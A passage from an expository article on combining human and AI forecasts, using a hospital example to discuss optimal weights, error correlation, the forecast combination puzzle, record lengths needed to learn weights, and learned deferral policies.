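| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 0.95 | 1.41 |

A negative weight means that if the nurse predicts a longer stay than the AI, the hospital should shorten the AI's estimate. This can make sense if the same evidence misleads both of them and misleads the nurse more, because the nurse's forecast indicates which way the AI has probably erred. The hospital would need a long record to justify acting on such a weight, and setting it to zero is safer.

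Amin and colleagues' cue model helps explain the boundary, if we ignore what anyone would believe without cues. Suppose the AI averages 90 equally good cues and the nurse averages 40. The nurse's error is then √(90/40), or 1.5 times the AI's, as in the example. If they share 30 cues, the nurse has ten private cues and the correlation between their errors is 30/√(90 × 40), or 0.5. If the AI used all 40 of the nurse's cues, the correlation would be 40/60, which is the boundary. In this model, the nurse's best weight is zero when the nurse has no private information.

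In this model, a weighted average also wastes much of the private information. The AI and the nurse have 100 different cues between them, and averaging them all would cut the squared error to 0.90. The best weighted average of the two forecasts cuts it only to 0.964, which is only about a third of the possible gain. The shared cues count in both forecasts, so each of the nurse's private cues gets about a quarter of the weight of a shared one.

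*Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) returns to this problem, which Granger had raised in 1989. If each forecaster has some private information, combining their forecasts with weights that add up to one can't produce the best possible forecast. The solution is to subtract some of another forecast, made from the shared information alone, though few hospitals will have one. In the example, the best estimate is 0.9 times the AI's forecast plus 0.4 times the nurse's, minus 0.3 times a forecast from the 30 shared cues.

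### How correlated human and AI errors are

There are still few measurements of error correlation, and they vary with the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and a single model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, which tended to fail on the same images.

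Differences of this size can make a less accurate human as useful as a second AI that is as accurate as the first. Suppose a hospital could add to its AI either an equally accurate model whose errors correlate with the AI's at 0.75, or a nurse whose errors are 1.5 times as large but correlate at only 0.3. With the best weights, either combination would have a squared error about 0.87 times that of the AI alone. The image correlations describe right and wrong answers, so one can't simply put them into a formula for numerical forecasts, but they suggest that a person may add diversity that another model does not.

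The evidence from forecasting is less encouraging. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Byun and Wilder also asked what a person needs to know about an AI before giving it any weight. A scientist can easily compare a language model's forecasts with their own for hundreds of possible experiments, but must run the experiments to learn which forecasts were right. If the scientist knows that the two sets of errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated, and that the model's forecasts have some minimum relationship with the truth, then giving the model a small weight is certain to reduce the expected squared error.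 If the errors are positively correlated, this guarantee requires a more accurate model or a less accurate scientist.

The same mathematics applies to a hospital that has tested its AI thoroughly but knows little about its nurses. Suppose the AI's forecasts explain 80% of the variation in outcomes. To be sure that giving a nurse some weight will help, the hospital must know that the covariance between the nurse's errors and the AI's is less than a fifth of the covariance between the nurse's forecasts and the outcomes. If the AI explains 95%, the limit is a twentieth. A nurse may still add something in either case, but the more the AI explains, the harder it is to be sure of this without a record of the nurse's results.

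### When an equal average helps

An equal average needs no estimated weights, which makes it attractive to an organisation with a short record. Let *r* be the human's error relative to the AI's, σ_H/σ_A. The average's squared error is (1 + *r*² + 2ρ*r*)/4 times the AI's, so it beats the AI alone only if

*r*² + 2ρ*r* < 3

If the two parties' errors are uncorrelated, an equal average beats the more accurate judgment alone only when *r* is below √3, or about 1.73. Bednarik and Schultze express the same limit in squared error, which can be up to three times as large for the less accurate party. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit on *r* falls to 1.30. Averaging equally with a nurse whose errors are 1.5 times as large as the AI's would therefore improve on the AI's judgment if their errors were uncorrelated, but would be worse than the AI alone at the correlation in the example.

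The rule about twice the best weight gives the same boundary. An equal average gives the human 50% of the weight, so it beats the AI alone only when the human's best weight is above 25%.

If the two parties are equally accurate, equal weights are best whatever the correlation. The squared error is then (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either party, or 0.75 times at a correlation of 0.5. But suppose the AI improves while the nurse's accuracy and the correlation of 0.5 stay the same. When the AI's error is two-thirds of the nurse's, the nurse's best weight has fallen from 50% to 14%. When the AI's error is half the nurse's, the nurse's best weight is zero. An organisation that adopted an equal average when its AI was new could therefore be losing accuracy a few upgrades later.

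### Managers and sales models

The best-known case for equal weights comes from business forecasting. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five forecasting situations in which a manager's judgment could supplement a simple statistical model. In all five, a combination of the two outperformed either alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 over the better of the two. They reported this as a 16% gain, which implies an increase from about 0.56 to 0.65. They tested the combinations by cross-validation, which scores a model on cases not used to fit it.

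That is a much larger gain than the nurse's. The unexplained variation fell by about a fifth, roughly what equal weighting would achieve for two equally accurate forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.6. A pair can gain that much only if the weaker party is nearly as good as the stronger one or makes quite different mistakes. The setting probably favoured both. The models were simple and built from databases, so they were less likely to be much more accurate than a competent manager, and the managers could draw on intuition that no database held. We can't safely assume either for a modern AI that reads the manager's notes.

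The gain from averaging a model's forecast with an expert's need not come from the expert's private information. Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, asked why such averages work even though experts' forecasts tend to be biased. Franses divided an expert's forecast into a part that a formula could reproduce and a part based on intuition. If the formula dominates, the average may do well because it combines two models, one of which is the expert's unwritten formula. Data from 1,221 cases supported this explanation. Where it holds, a company could write down the expert's formula, combine it with its own model, and get much of the benefit without asking the expert again.

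### Biased forecasts and changing accuracy

The formulas assume that neither party's forecasts are too high or too low on average. In the hospital example, if the nurse overestimated stays by 1.3 days on average and nobody corrected for it, even the nurse's 14% weight would add enough bias to cancel the whole gain. The usual remedy is to subtract each party's average past error from its forecasts before combining them.

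Bias can also make a combination look more useful than it is. One of Bates and Granger's examples used two trend lines to forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965. Clements reports a later reanalysis. The squared errors totalled 263 for the straight line and 84 for the exponential curve. Giving the straight line a weight of 0.16 reduced the total to 79, whereas an equal average would have raised it to about 110. But the straight line tended to forecast too little and the curve too much, so the combination worked largely by cancelling opposite biases. Once the analysts had corrected each forecast using its past errors, the curve's squared errors totalled 77, and no positive weight on the straight line reduced that total.

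A constant correction does not remove errors that come in runs, such as a nurse underestimating every stay during a flu outbreak. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) corrects these by adding the expected error, given what is known at the time, to the combined forecast. The weights also depend on both parties' accuracy staying the same, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations* is an assumption of the original theory. A new version of the AI could immediately make the old weights wrong.

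### Yes-or-no judgments

"Admit" and "send home" can't be averaged. If the AI's verdict has 86% of the weight and the nurse's has 14%, weighting the verdicts gives the same result as always following the AI.

Weighting their probabilities leaves the nurse only slightly more influence. Suppose the hospital admits a patient when the combined probability of a complication is above 50%. Even a completely certain nurse can change the decision only if the AI's estimate is between about 42% and 58%. Under the odds rule, strong enough evidence can reverse any estimate short of certainty.

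Improving a numerical estimate can also lead a decision-maker to reject a project after hearing good news about it. Byun and Wilder consider a decision-maker who invests in a project only if it is likely enough to exceed a quality standard. They point out that good news can raise the project's expected quality but lower its chance of meeting the standard. Suppose the standard is 10 and the estimate is 6, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of exceeding 10 is about 9%. An encouraging second opinion raises the estimate to 6.5 but also reduces the standard deviation to 2, so the chance falls to about 4%. A decision-maker who requires a chance above 5% would invest before hearing the second opinion but not after.

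### The same weight for every case

A reliability weight describes the nurse's accuracy across all patients, but the nurse often has decisive private information about one patient and none about the next. Suppose the AI predicts that a patient will stay another six days, but the nurse has just watched the patient leave with their family. Combining the AI's 6 and the nurse's 0 with the best fixed weight gives a forecast of 5.1 days. The weight on the nurse's judgment is too low in this case, and it is too high on ordinary days when the nurse has no private information.

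Suppose the nurse's standard deviation of 1.5 days covers two kinds of case. For a tenth of patients, the nurse knows something decisive and has a standard deviation of only 0.3 days. For the rest, it is 1.58 days. The AI's is 1 day for both groups. Using the nurse's forecast for that tenth and the AI's for everyone else gives a squared error of 0.91, compared with 0.964 for the best fixed weight. The gain depends on recognising those patients before the outcome is known. If the nurse picked a tenth of patients at random, the squared error would rise to about 1.13.

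## Why estimated weights often lose to simple ones

A hospital has to estimate from past patients how large its AI's and its nurse's errors are and how strongly those errors correlate, so weights such as the 86–14 split will be somewhat wrong. The gap between an estimated weight and the true best one is called *estimation error*. Since Bates and Granger's paper, forecasters have repeatedly found that weights fitted to past results do no better than a simple average, and often do worse.

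Economists call this the *combination puzzle*, a name that comes from Stock and Watson (2004), who forecast output growth in seven developed countries. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015), they built many small models, each using one economic variable, and compared several ways of combining the models' forecasts. The best methods included the simple average and others that let past results change the weights very little. This is puzzling because equal weights are always an option when someone fits weights to data, so a good fitting method should do at least as well as the simple average.

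### How much simple averages win by

The simple average's advantage ranges from trivial to enormous. Smith and Wallis (2009) re-examined an example from Stock and Watson's work and concluded, in a passage that Claeskens and colleagues quote, that the simple average's gain had "no practical significance". *Corrected Forecast Combinations* reports a recent case that combined forecasts of American unemployment from six professional forecasters. Each quarter, the analysts refitted the weights to all the earlier results and used them for the next forecast. From 2006 to 2019, the weighted forecast's squared error was 3% higher than the simple average's.

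Qian and colleagues found much larger losses when they combined forecasts from 13 or 14 forecasters in the same American survey, using data from 1968 to 1990. A regression with one weight for each forecaster had a squared error 64% to 117% higher than the simple average's, depending on the variable and the method of filling in missing forecasts. The period contains only 89 quarters, and the first set of weights came from about 22 of them, so the regression had very little data for each weight. A cruder method, which weighted forecasters by their past accuracy and ignored the correlations between them, did as well as the simple average or up to 5% better.

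Simple averages do well across many problems, though they usually aren't the best method for any one of them. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition. They also cite Gastinger and colleagues (2021), who tested many combination methods on data from different sources. The best method varied by source, but simple averages gained more on average than the complex methods.

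### The cost of a misestimated weight

A weight that is off by *g* costs *g*²*D*, where *D* measures how widely the two forecasts differ. The hospital does not know *g*, but it can work out how large *g*² will be on average. Finding the best weight from past cases is a regression with one coefficient. In such a regression, the average squared mistake in the coefficient is about *V*/(*nD*), where *V* is the squared error at the best weight and *n* is the number of past cases. Multiplying by *D* gives the cost:

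expected cost of estimating the weight ≈ *V*/*n*

*D* cancels out because wide disagreements between the AI and the nurse make a wrong weight more harmful but also make it easier to see which of them is usually closer to the truth.

Estimating a weight from 30 past cases should therefore raise the squared error by about a thirtieth, or 3.3%. Claeskens and colleagues ran simulations with 30 observations, repeating each a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimated weights gave a squared error 3–4% higher than equal weights did, close to the expected 3.3%. When one forecast was far more accurate, estimated weights instead reduced the squared error by up to about 15%.

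Smith and Wallis had already identified error in estimating the weights as the reason equal weights often do better. They studied the case where equal weights are the best, so any departure from them is estimation error. Estimating the weights reduced accuracy only slightly, but brought no gain to offset the loss.

Claeskens and colleagues added that estimated weights can bias a combination even when both forecasts are unbiased. The bias equals the covariance between the AI's weight and the gap between the two forecasts, so it arises if, for example, the AI tends to get extra weight when its forecast is higher than the nurse's. In the simulations the bias was negligible, and almost all the damage came from the variability of the weights. A hospital that estimates the weight from last year's patients and applies it to this year's has little reason to worry about the bias.

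Wang and colleagues describe a result by Zischke and colleagues (2022) that, as the record grows without limit, estimating the weights adds neither bias nor variability to the combination's performance. This is compatible with the account above, because *V*/*n* also approaches zero as *n* grows. But a hospital with 30 scored cases is in the situation that Claeskens and colleagues simulated.

Smith and Wallis recommended ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its squared error, which leaves less to estimate. This works well for two equally accurate forecasters, because the weights stay near 50%. But at the hospital, the method would give the nurse too much weight to improve on the AI alone, and a longer record would only bring that weight closer to 31%, which is still too high.

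### How little the best weights can gain

A 3% loss of accuracy from estimating the weights explains the puzzle only if the best weights would have gained less than 3%. *On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examines how large that gain can be. It uses American professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth from 1968 to 2019, with 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had made predictions for the same quarters. On new data, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups.

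The errors of the forecasters in the survey were similar in size and positively correlated. Elliott and Liao generated many random sets of correlations for equally accurate forecasters, allowing no negative correlations and no negative best weights. In the vast majority of sets, the simple average's squared error was less than 5% above the best possible. Estimating the weights from *n* past cases adds error that grows with the number of forecasts, *m*, and is at least (*m* − 1)/*n* of the best possible squared error. With seven forecasters and 100 cases, this is at least 6%, which is more than the best weights could gain over the simple average in nearly all of the sets. With 200 cases, it is at least 3%, which still exceeds the possible gain in about 90% of the sets.

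Equal weighting did worst when some of the forecasters were near-copies of one another, because it counted the same opinion several times. The best weighting in that case was also simple. It dropped the near-copies and averaged the others equally.

A nurse and an AI may differ much more than two economists who read the same statistics. In the hospital example, an equal average has a squared error 23% above the best possible, so weights estimated from even a short record can improve on it. Always following the AI is a harder rule to beat, because its squared error is only 3.7% above the best possible and a modest amount of estimation error can cancel the gain from estimating weights.

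### Matching the best source or improving on it

Qian and colleagues argue that people often create the puzzle by choosing a method that doesn't suit their problem. *Combining for improvement* means trying to beat every individual source, which is possible when the sources hold different information. *Combining for adaptation* means trying only to match the best source without knowing which one that is, which makes sense when one source already uses nearly all the useful information.

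In one of their simulations, the first forecast came from the true model and the second was an average of past outcomes. Nothing could improve on the first forecast for long, and the best method was an adaptive one that moved weight towards whichever source had the better record. A regression that estimated the best weights always did worse than the adaptive method, and it also lost to the simple average of the two forecasts when the outcomes were noisy. In another simulation, each forecast used one of two independent causes of the outcome. The adaptive method lost to the simple average because neither source was good enough alone. The regression did best, except when noise made the weights too hard to estimate.

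Adaptation also adds less error. With *K* sources and a long enough record of *n* cases, the unavoidable added error is proportional to log(*K*)/*n* for adaptation and to *K* log(1 + *n*/*K*)/*n* for improvement. For 14 sources and 200 cases, if we ignore the constants, improvement adds about 14 times as much error.

When a radiologist and an AI look at the same mammogram, the sensible goal is usually adaptation, which means finding out which of them reads the images better and deferring to that one. A nurse who examines patients the AI never observes may have enough private information to make improvement possible. If nobody knows which situation applies, Qian and colleagues suggest treating the simple average, the adaptive forecast and the regression forecast as three new sources and using the adaptive method to choose among them. On the survey data, the results ranged from 10% better than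 the simple average to 3% worse. Qian and colleagues conclude that the methods that lost to simple averages were not sophisticated enough.

They also give reasons to think that published results make simple averages look better than they are. Researchers usually discard poor forecasters before they start, and may be less likely to mention the simple average when it does badly. A hospital that averaged its AI's forecasts with those of every employee would not have screened out the poor forecasters, and one very bad forecaster can ruin an equal average.

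Estimated weights get worse when conditions change over time, because old results no longer describe the present. Qian and colleagues simulated a process that changed abruptly twice in 150 periods. Three methods of estimating weights all did worse than the simple average when they used the whole history. Using only the latest 20 observations made the adaptive method 5% better than the simple average, but it made the regression 64% worse, since 20 observations were too few to estimate its six weights.

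Errors that come in runs also contribute to the puzzle. In the unemployment example, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* reports that adding half of the previous quarter's error to each forecast took the estimated weights from 3% worse than the uncorrected simple average to 41% better. The same correction improved the simple average by 49%, so it remained more accurate. Forecasters could not have achieved all of this improvement, because they would not yet have known the previous quarter's error when they made the next forecast.

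### Differences too small to detect

Researchers often keep equal weights unless estimated weights beat them by a statistically significant margin. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) found in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that this test is very weak. In one simulation, the best weight was 25%, so equal weighting was clearly wrong. They used half of each sample to estimate the weight and the other half to compare the forecasts. In samples of fewer than 1,000 observations, the test rejected equal weighting less than half the time.

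The test is weak because the curve of squared error against weight is nearly flat at the bottom, so a moderate mistake in the weight changes the squared error much less than luck in the test cases does. Frazier and colleagues proved that the smallest mistake the test can reliably detect shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. Detecting a mistake half as large therefore takes about 16 times as many cases.

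They trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards. Fitting the models and weights together avoids it, but a hospital can't do that when one of the forecasts comes from a nurse, because it can't refit a nurse's judgment as it would a model.

Weak tests explain why studies so often fail to show that estimated weights are better, but estimation error is needed to explain why those weights are so often worse. If a trial finds no significant difference between following an AI and giving staff 20% of the weight, an organisation could misread this as proof that its staff add nothing.

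### The break-even record for one human and one AI

An organisation can calculate roughly how long a record it needs before a learned weight is worth having. Suppose a fixed rule has a squared error of *S*. The learned weight has an expected squared error of *V* + *V*/*n*, so it does better once

*n* > *V*/(*S* − *V*)

In the hospital example, *V* is 0.964. An equal average has a squared error of 1.19, so its break-even point is 4.3 cases, and a learned weight does better from about the fifth case. Always following the AI has a squared error of 1, so its break-even point is 27 cases.

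We can also write the break-even points in terms of *r*, the human's error relative to the AI's, and the error correlation ρ:

- to beat an equal average: *n* > 4*r*²(1 − ρ²)/(*r*² − 1)²
- to beat always following the AI: *n* > *r*²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ*r*)²

The numbers in the table come from these formulas, with the correlation fixed at 0.5. The smallest numbers are rough because *V*/*n* is a poor approximation when *n* is tiny.

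| Nurse's error relative to the AI's | Nurse's best weight | Cases needed to beat an equal average | Cases needed to beat always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | Never beats it | 3 |
| 1.25 | 29% | 15 | 9 |
| 1.50 | 14% | 5 | 27 |
| 1.75 | 5% | 3 | 147 |
| 2.00 | 0% | 2 | Never beats it |

A simple rule is hard to beat when its weights are close to the best ones. Equal weighting is known for being hard to beat because economists mostly combine forecasters of similar accuracy, for whom the best weights are nearly equal. As an AI becomes more accurate than the people who check it, always following the AI gradually replaces equal weighting as the simple rule that is hard to beat.

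The best simple rule may also lie between these two. Suppose the hospital fixes the nurse's weight at 20% without looking at any data. The squared error is then 0.970, which is better than the AI alone, and a learned weight would need about 169 cases to do better. With a fixed weight of 10%, it would need 300. The hospital's guess can be rough, since any positive weight below 29% beats the AI alone, and the hospital could borrow a figure from a similar ward.

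The number of cases a learned weight needs to beat the AI alone depends heavily on the correlation between the nurse's errors and the AI's. If the nurse's error is 1.5 times the AI's, the weight needs about 6 cases at a correlation of 0.25, 27 at 0.5, and 144 at 0.6. With 27 cases, the hospital's estimate of the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the hospital could easily mistake 0.6 for 0.5.

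A hospital therefore can't easily tell when it has passed the break-even point. After 27 cases, the nurse's estimated weight has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is as large as the weight itself. The true weight is two standard errors from zero only after 108 cases, and a conventional test needs about 210 to have an 80% chance of detecting that the nurse deserves any weight. For much of that time, the learned weight is the better choice on average, but the hospital can't yet prove it.

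### What the break-even figures assume

The figures of 5 and 27 cases are minimums because they rest on favourable assumptions. Elliott and Liao describe their formula for the error added by estimation as a best case. If errors are normally distributed, the exact error added by estimating one weight is *V*/(*n* − 2), a form that also appears in one of Qian and colleagues' derivations. This raises each break-even point by two cases, to about 7 and 29.

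The calculation also assumes unbiased forecasts. If the AI is unbiased but the hospital has to estimate both the weight and a correction for the nurse's bias, the break-even point against the AI alone doubles to about 54 cases.

Each case must also add new information. If a flu outbreak leads the nurse to underestimate every stay for a week, the hospital learns much less from 27 patients that week than from 27 spread across the year. When a new version of the AI is introduced, the hospital may have to start collecting cases again. It must also learn the outcome of every case, or at least of a representative sample, which it cannot do where the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

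The formulas apply to numerical forecasts scored by squared error, with weights that add up to one. They don't give how many cases are needed to learn when a yes-or-no override is right.

### One weight or two hundred

Organisations rarely have just one overseer and one kind of case. Suppose the hospital has 20 nurses and 10 types of patient, and wants a separate weight for each of the 200 combinations. If every combination resembles the one in the example, each weight needs about 27 scored cases to beat the AI alone, so the hospital needs about 5,400 in total.

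Even that figure holds only if the cases are spread evenly. A nurse who sees two patients of a rare type each year would need more than 13 years to see 27 of them, and the hospital will probably have replaced its AI several times by then.

With a smaller record, separate weights can produce larger errors than the AI alone. If the hospital has 1,000 scored cases, each of the 200 weights is estimated from only five, and the expected squared error is about 1.16, compared with 1 for the AI alone. Using all 1,000 cases to estimate a single weight for everyone would give an expected squared error of about 0.965, which is almost the best possible when all the nurses are alike.

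Nurses differ, and a single shared weight doesn't account for that. Suppose the best weights vary between combinations of nurse and patient type with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while *V* and *D* stay the same. Using one shared weight then adds 0.0175 to the squared error, raising it to 0.982, which is still lower than the error from always following the AI. Separate weights beat the shared one only after about 55 cases for each combination, or 11,000 in total. They need fewer cases when nurses differ more. If the standard deviation were 20 points, about 14 cases for each combination would be enough.

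The hospital can also start from the shared weight and move each nurse's weight only part of the way towards that nurse's own estimate, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. With a standard deviation of 10 points and 27 cases for each combination, the best compromise moves the weight about a third of the way. If a nurse's own record suggests a weight of 44% and the shared weight is 14%, the hospital should use about 24%. As the nurse's record grows, the hospital can move the weight further.

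Limits on the weights have a similar effect. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that requiring weights to be non-negative and add up to one is equivalent to shrinking some of the estimated variances and covariances. This matters most when forecasts are highly correlated, because the unrestricted weights are then likely to be negative. In the hospital example, a nurse whose true best weight is 14% will get a negative estimate about one time in six after 27 cases, and about one time in three after five. If the hospital replaces a negative estimate with zero, it follows the AI alone until it has a longer record.

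## Fixed deference rules and learned override policies compared

Instead of using the same weight for every case, an organisation can use *routing*, which means choosing either the human's answer or the AI's in each case. It can set the routing rule in advance or fit it to past cases, but a fitted rule is subject to estimation error, as fitted weights are.

A *fixed deference rule* stays the same regardless of the track record of the people and the AI it covers. Examples include "always follow the AI" and "average the human's and the AI's estimates." A hospital might also let staff override the AI only for facts on a written list, such as the presence of a dialysis catheter, or send a case to a clinician whenever the AI's confidence falls below a set level.

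A *learned override policy* is based on past cases with known outcomes. It might predict from a patient's chart whether the clinician or the AI is more likely to be right. Or a hospital might score each clinician's past overrides and let only those with a proven record continue overriding the AI.

### A fact missing in one case in ten

Suppose an AI's forecast is exactly right in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the AI misses a fact that moves the outcome by 10 units, up or down with equal probability. A human's forecast is always off by 5 units, too high or too low at random. The AI's mean squared error is 10% of 10², or 10, and the human's is 5², or 25.

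| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always follow the human | 25 |
| Always follow the AI | 10 |
| Average the two equally | 8.75 |
| Use the best constant weights (71% AI, 29% human) | 7.1 |
| Override exactly when the fact is present | 2.5 |

The human could do even better by adjusting the AI's forecast instead of replacing it, as people did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. If the human could judge the fact's effect to within 2 units, the error would be at most 0.4.

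Nobody recognises such facts perfectly. Call the share of cases with the fact in which the human overrides the *hit rate*, *h*, and the share of ordinary cases in which they override the *false-alarm rate*, *f*. A hit replaces a squared error of 100 with one of 25, saving 75, and a false alarm adds 25. The mean squared error is therefore

10 − 7.5*h* + 22.5*f*

Overriding beats always following the AI only if *h* is more than three times *f*. This is the odds rule again, since *h*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of the human's impression that the AI has missed something. The odds that the fact is present are 1 to 9, and overriding is worthwhile once they reach 1 to 3, so the impression needs a likelihood ratio of 3. At that point only a quarter of the overrides are hits. The more-than-half test doesn't apply, because a hit saves three times as much as a false alarm adds.

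A human with an 80% hit rate improves on the AI if their false-alarm rate is no higher than about 27%. They also beat the constant weights only if that rate is below about 14%.

The weights can also depend on the human's impression of whether the fact is present. If that impression has an 80% hit rate and a 14% false-alarm rate, replacing the AI's forecast outright does about as well as using constant weights. Giving the human 61% of the weight when they think the fact is present, and 9% otherwise, reduces the error to about 5. But this requires a record of past impressions to estimate how reliable they are.

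### Lists and limits

A list of permitted facts can keep false alarms low without measuring anyone's record. Staff can reliably tell whether a patient has a catheter, for example, so they will rarely override by mistake. But nobody can list every fact that might matter. Even so, in the example, a list that covers only half of the missing facts, with 1% false alarms, gives an error of about 6.5. That is lower than the error for a perceptive human who catches 80% of the facts but raises false alarms in 14% of ordinary cases.

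Another fixed rule puts a limit on the AI's output. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station whose software recommends charging $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager caps the price at $5.00. The final price is the lower of the software's recommendation and the manager's cap.

Chen and colleagues found that such a cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the cap does not. Even when data are plentiful, however, the cap can help if the algorithm lacks data on competitors' prices, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or uses data that contain errors. Only the competitors' prices are private information in the sense used here. In the other two situations, the manager helps because a crude rule of thumb is less sensitive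 to the algorithm's mistakes.

### Learning when to defer

Machine learning researchers had long trained models to decline cases they were not confident about, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out that the right penalty depends on who takes over. In their example, a model that is bad at detecting unpigmented melanomas should pass such cases to a doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

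Madras and colleagues' method, *learning to defer*, trains a model to either predict or pass the case to a human, so as to minimise their combined errors. It allows for a human who has information the model lacks but may also be biased or inconsistent. They tested it with simulated decision-makers on partly synthetic data, so the results are evidence that the method can use a human's strengths, but not that real overseers have them.

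Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the rule that minimises wrong answers. The system should defer if, given the data the AI has on the case, the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. Learning this rule requires past cases that include the AI's inputs, the human's answer and the true outcome. Mozannar and Sontag trained the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model too simple to handle every kind of case could specialise in those the human finds hard.

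Such a rule has to work without the human's private information, which Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge makes the task hard. In the example of the missing fact, it can be impossible. If nothing in the AI's data indicates the fact, the expected squared error is the same in every case, 10 for the AI and 25 for the human, so the best rule is never to defer. A human who looked at every case and recognised the fact would reduce the error to 2.5.

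A learned rule can do better if the data contain a clue to which patients have facts the AI misses. Suppose a fifth of patients have had recent surgery, and these patients account for 80% of the missed facts. The AI's expected squared error is 40 for them and 2.5 for everyone else. If the hospital uses the human's forecast for all surgical patients, the overall error is 7. If the human instead examines the surgical patients and overrides only when the fact is present, the overall error falls to 4. This achieves 80% of the possible gain while the human examines only a fifth of the patients.

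These systems are also hard to train. Computers can't easily minimise the combined number of errors directly, so developers have them minimise a smoother substitute. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that training with early substitutes could miss a perfect combination of model and deferral rule even when the candidates included one. Later substitutes fixed this in some settings.

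Some learned policies have only one number to learn, which limits estimation error. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, studied software that assigns patients to appointment slots. It makes the assignments it is most confident about and leaves the others to a person. It learns how many patients to leave to the person by trying different numbers and gradually favouring those that work best. With 800 participants, the combination outperformed both the people and the algorithm working alone. However, the researchers had given the participants more accurate information than the algorithm, an advantage that hospital staff may not have.

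A learned policy can also change the accuracy of the people it relies on, because it determines which cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where one class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods could defer a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. This may be sensible, since a model trained on few examples of a class is likely to be bad at recognising it. But in a separate test, 226 people classified galaxy images that a model had deferred, and when most of the images belonged to one class, people became less accurate on that class, apparently because they expected a more even mix and second-guessed themselves. If a hospital fits a policy to its clinicians' past accuracy, their accuracy may change once the policy is in use.

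### The no-free-lunch theorem

Following whichever party is more confident needs no record, but it can be less accurate than following the least accurate party, even when everyone is calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, which considers all fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. They proved that such a rule is guaranteed never to be less accurate than the least accurate party only if it always follows the same party, apart from ties at 50% and cases where another party is completely certain.

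The method of their proof can produce a small example. Of 34 patients, six are ill:

| Patients | Condition | AI's estimate that they are ill | Clinician's estimate | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 20% | Well |
| 2 | Well | 60% | 0% | Well |
| 12 | Well | 0% | 20% | Well |
| 3 | Ill | 20% | 60% | Well |
| 2 | Well | 0% | 60% | Well |
| 12 | Well | 20% | 0% | Well |

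The AI and the clinician are both calibrated. For example, of the five patients the AI gives a 60% chance of being ill, three are ill. Working alone, the AI makes five mistakes, because it misses three ill patients and diagnoses illness in two healthy ones. The clinician alone also makes five. Following whichever is more confident produces six mistakes, because every patient is declared healthy. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same six.

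A hospital that had recorded both parties' estimates and the outcomes could do far better. Whenever one party said 60% and the other 20%, the patient was ill, so a rule fitted to this record would make no mistakes. Calibration describes how reliable each party is alone, but a routing rule must be based on how reliable each one is when the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require either such joint data or independent predictions, and independence is hard to ensure when a person and an AI use the same chart.

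The hospital also makes only three mistakes if it follows the AI except when the clinician is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a model for human oversight, in which one party makes the decisions and the other corrects only obvious errors. Their model closely resembles Meehl's treatment of the broken leg. But the guarantee holds only if the clinician's certainty is always justified. A clinician who is right 95% of the time when feeling certain could still make the results worse, because the mistakes might be concentrated in the cases where the AI disagrees.

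The theorem rules out guarantees, but it does not show that bad cases like this one are common. It also concerns counts of right and wrong answers. If a hospital instead scores probabilities by squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse-scoring party.

### Overseers with different goals

An overseer with valuable private information may have different goals from the organisation. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asked when an organisation should let such a person decide. One example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Reports with high enough scores are automatically investigated, and a social worker decides whether to investigate the others. The worker may know things about a family that the algorithm does not,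 but may also investigate too rarely because investigations take effort.

Suppose the county wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 30%, while the worker investigates only above 50%. The algorithm estimates the risk for one report at 40%. If the worker's private information will move the risk to either 20% or 60%, the county should let the worker decide, since it would agree with the decision in both cases. But if the information will move the risk only to 35% or 45%, the worker will drop the report in both cases, even though the county would want it investigated.

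Xu proved that this holds generally for yes-or-no decisions in which the private information can point one of two ways. Letting the overseer decide is strictly better only if the overseer would decide differently depending on the information and the organisation would agree with the decision in each case. The information must therefore be strong enough to move the probability across the whole range in which the two parties disagree.

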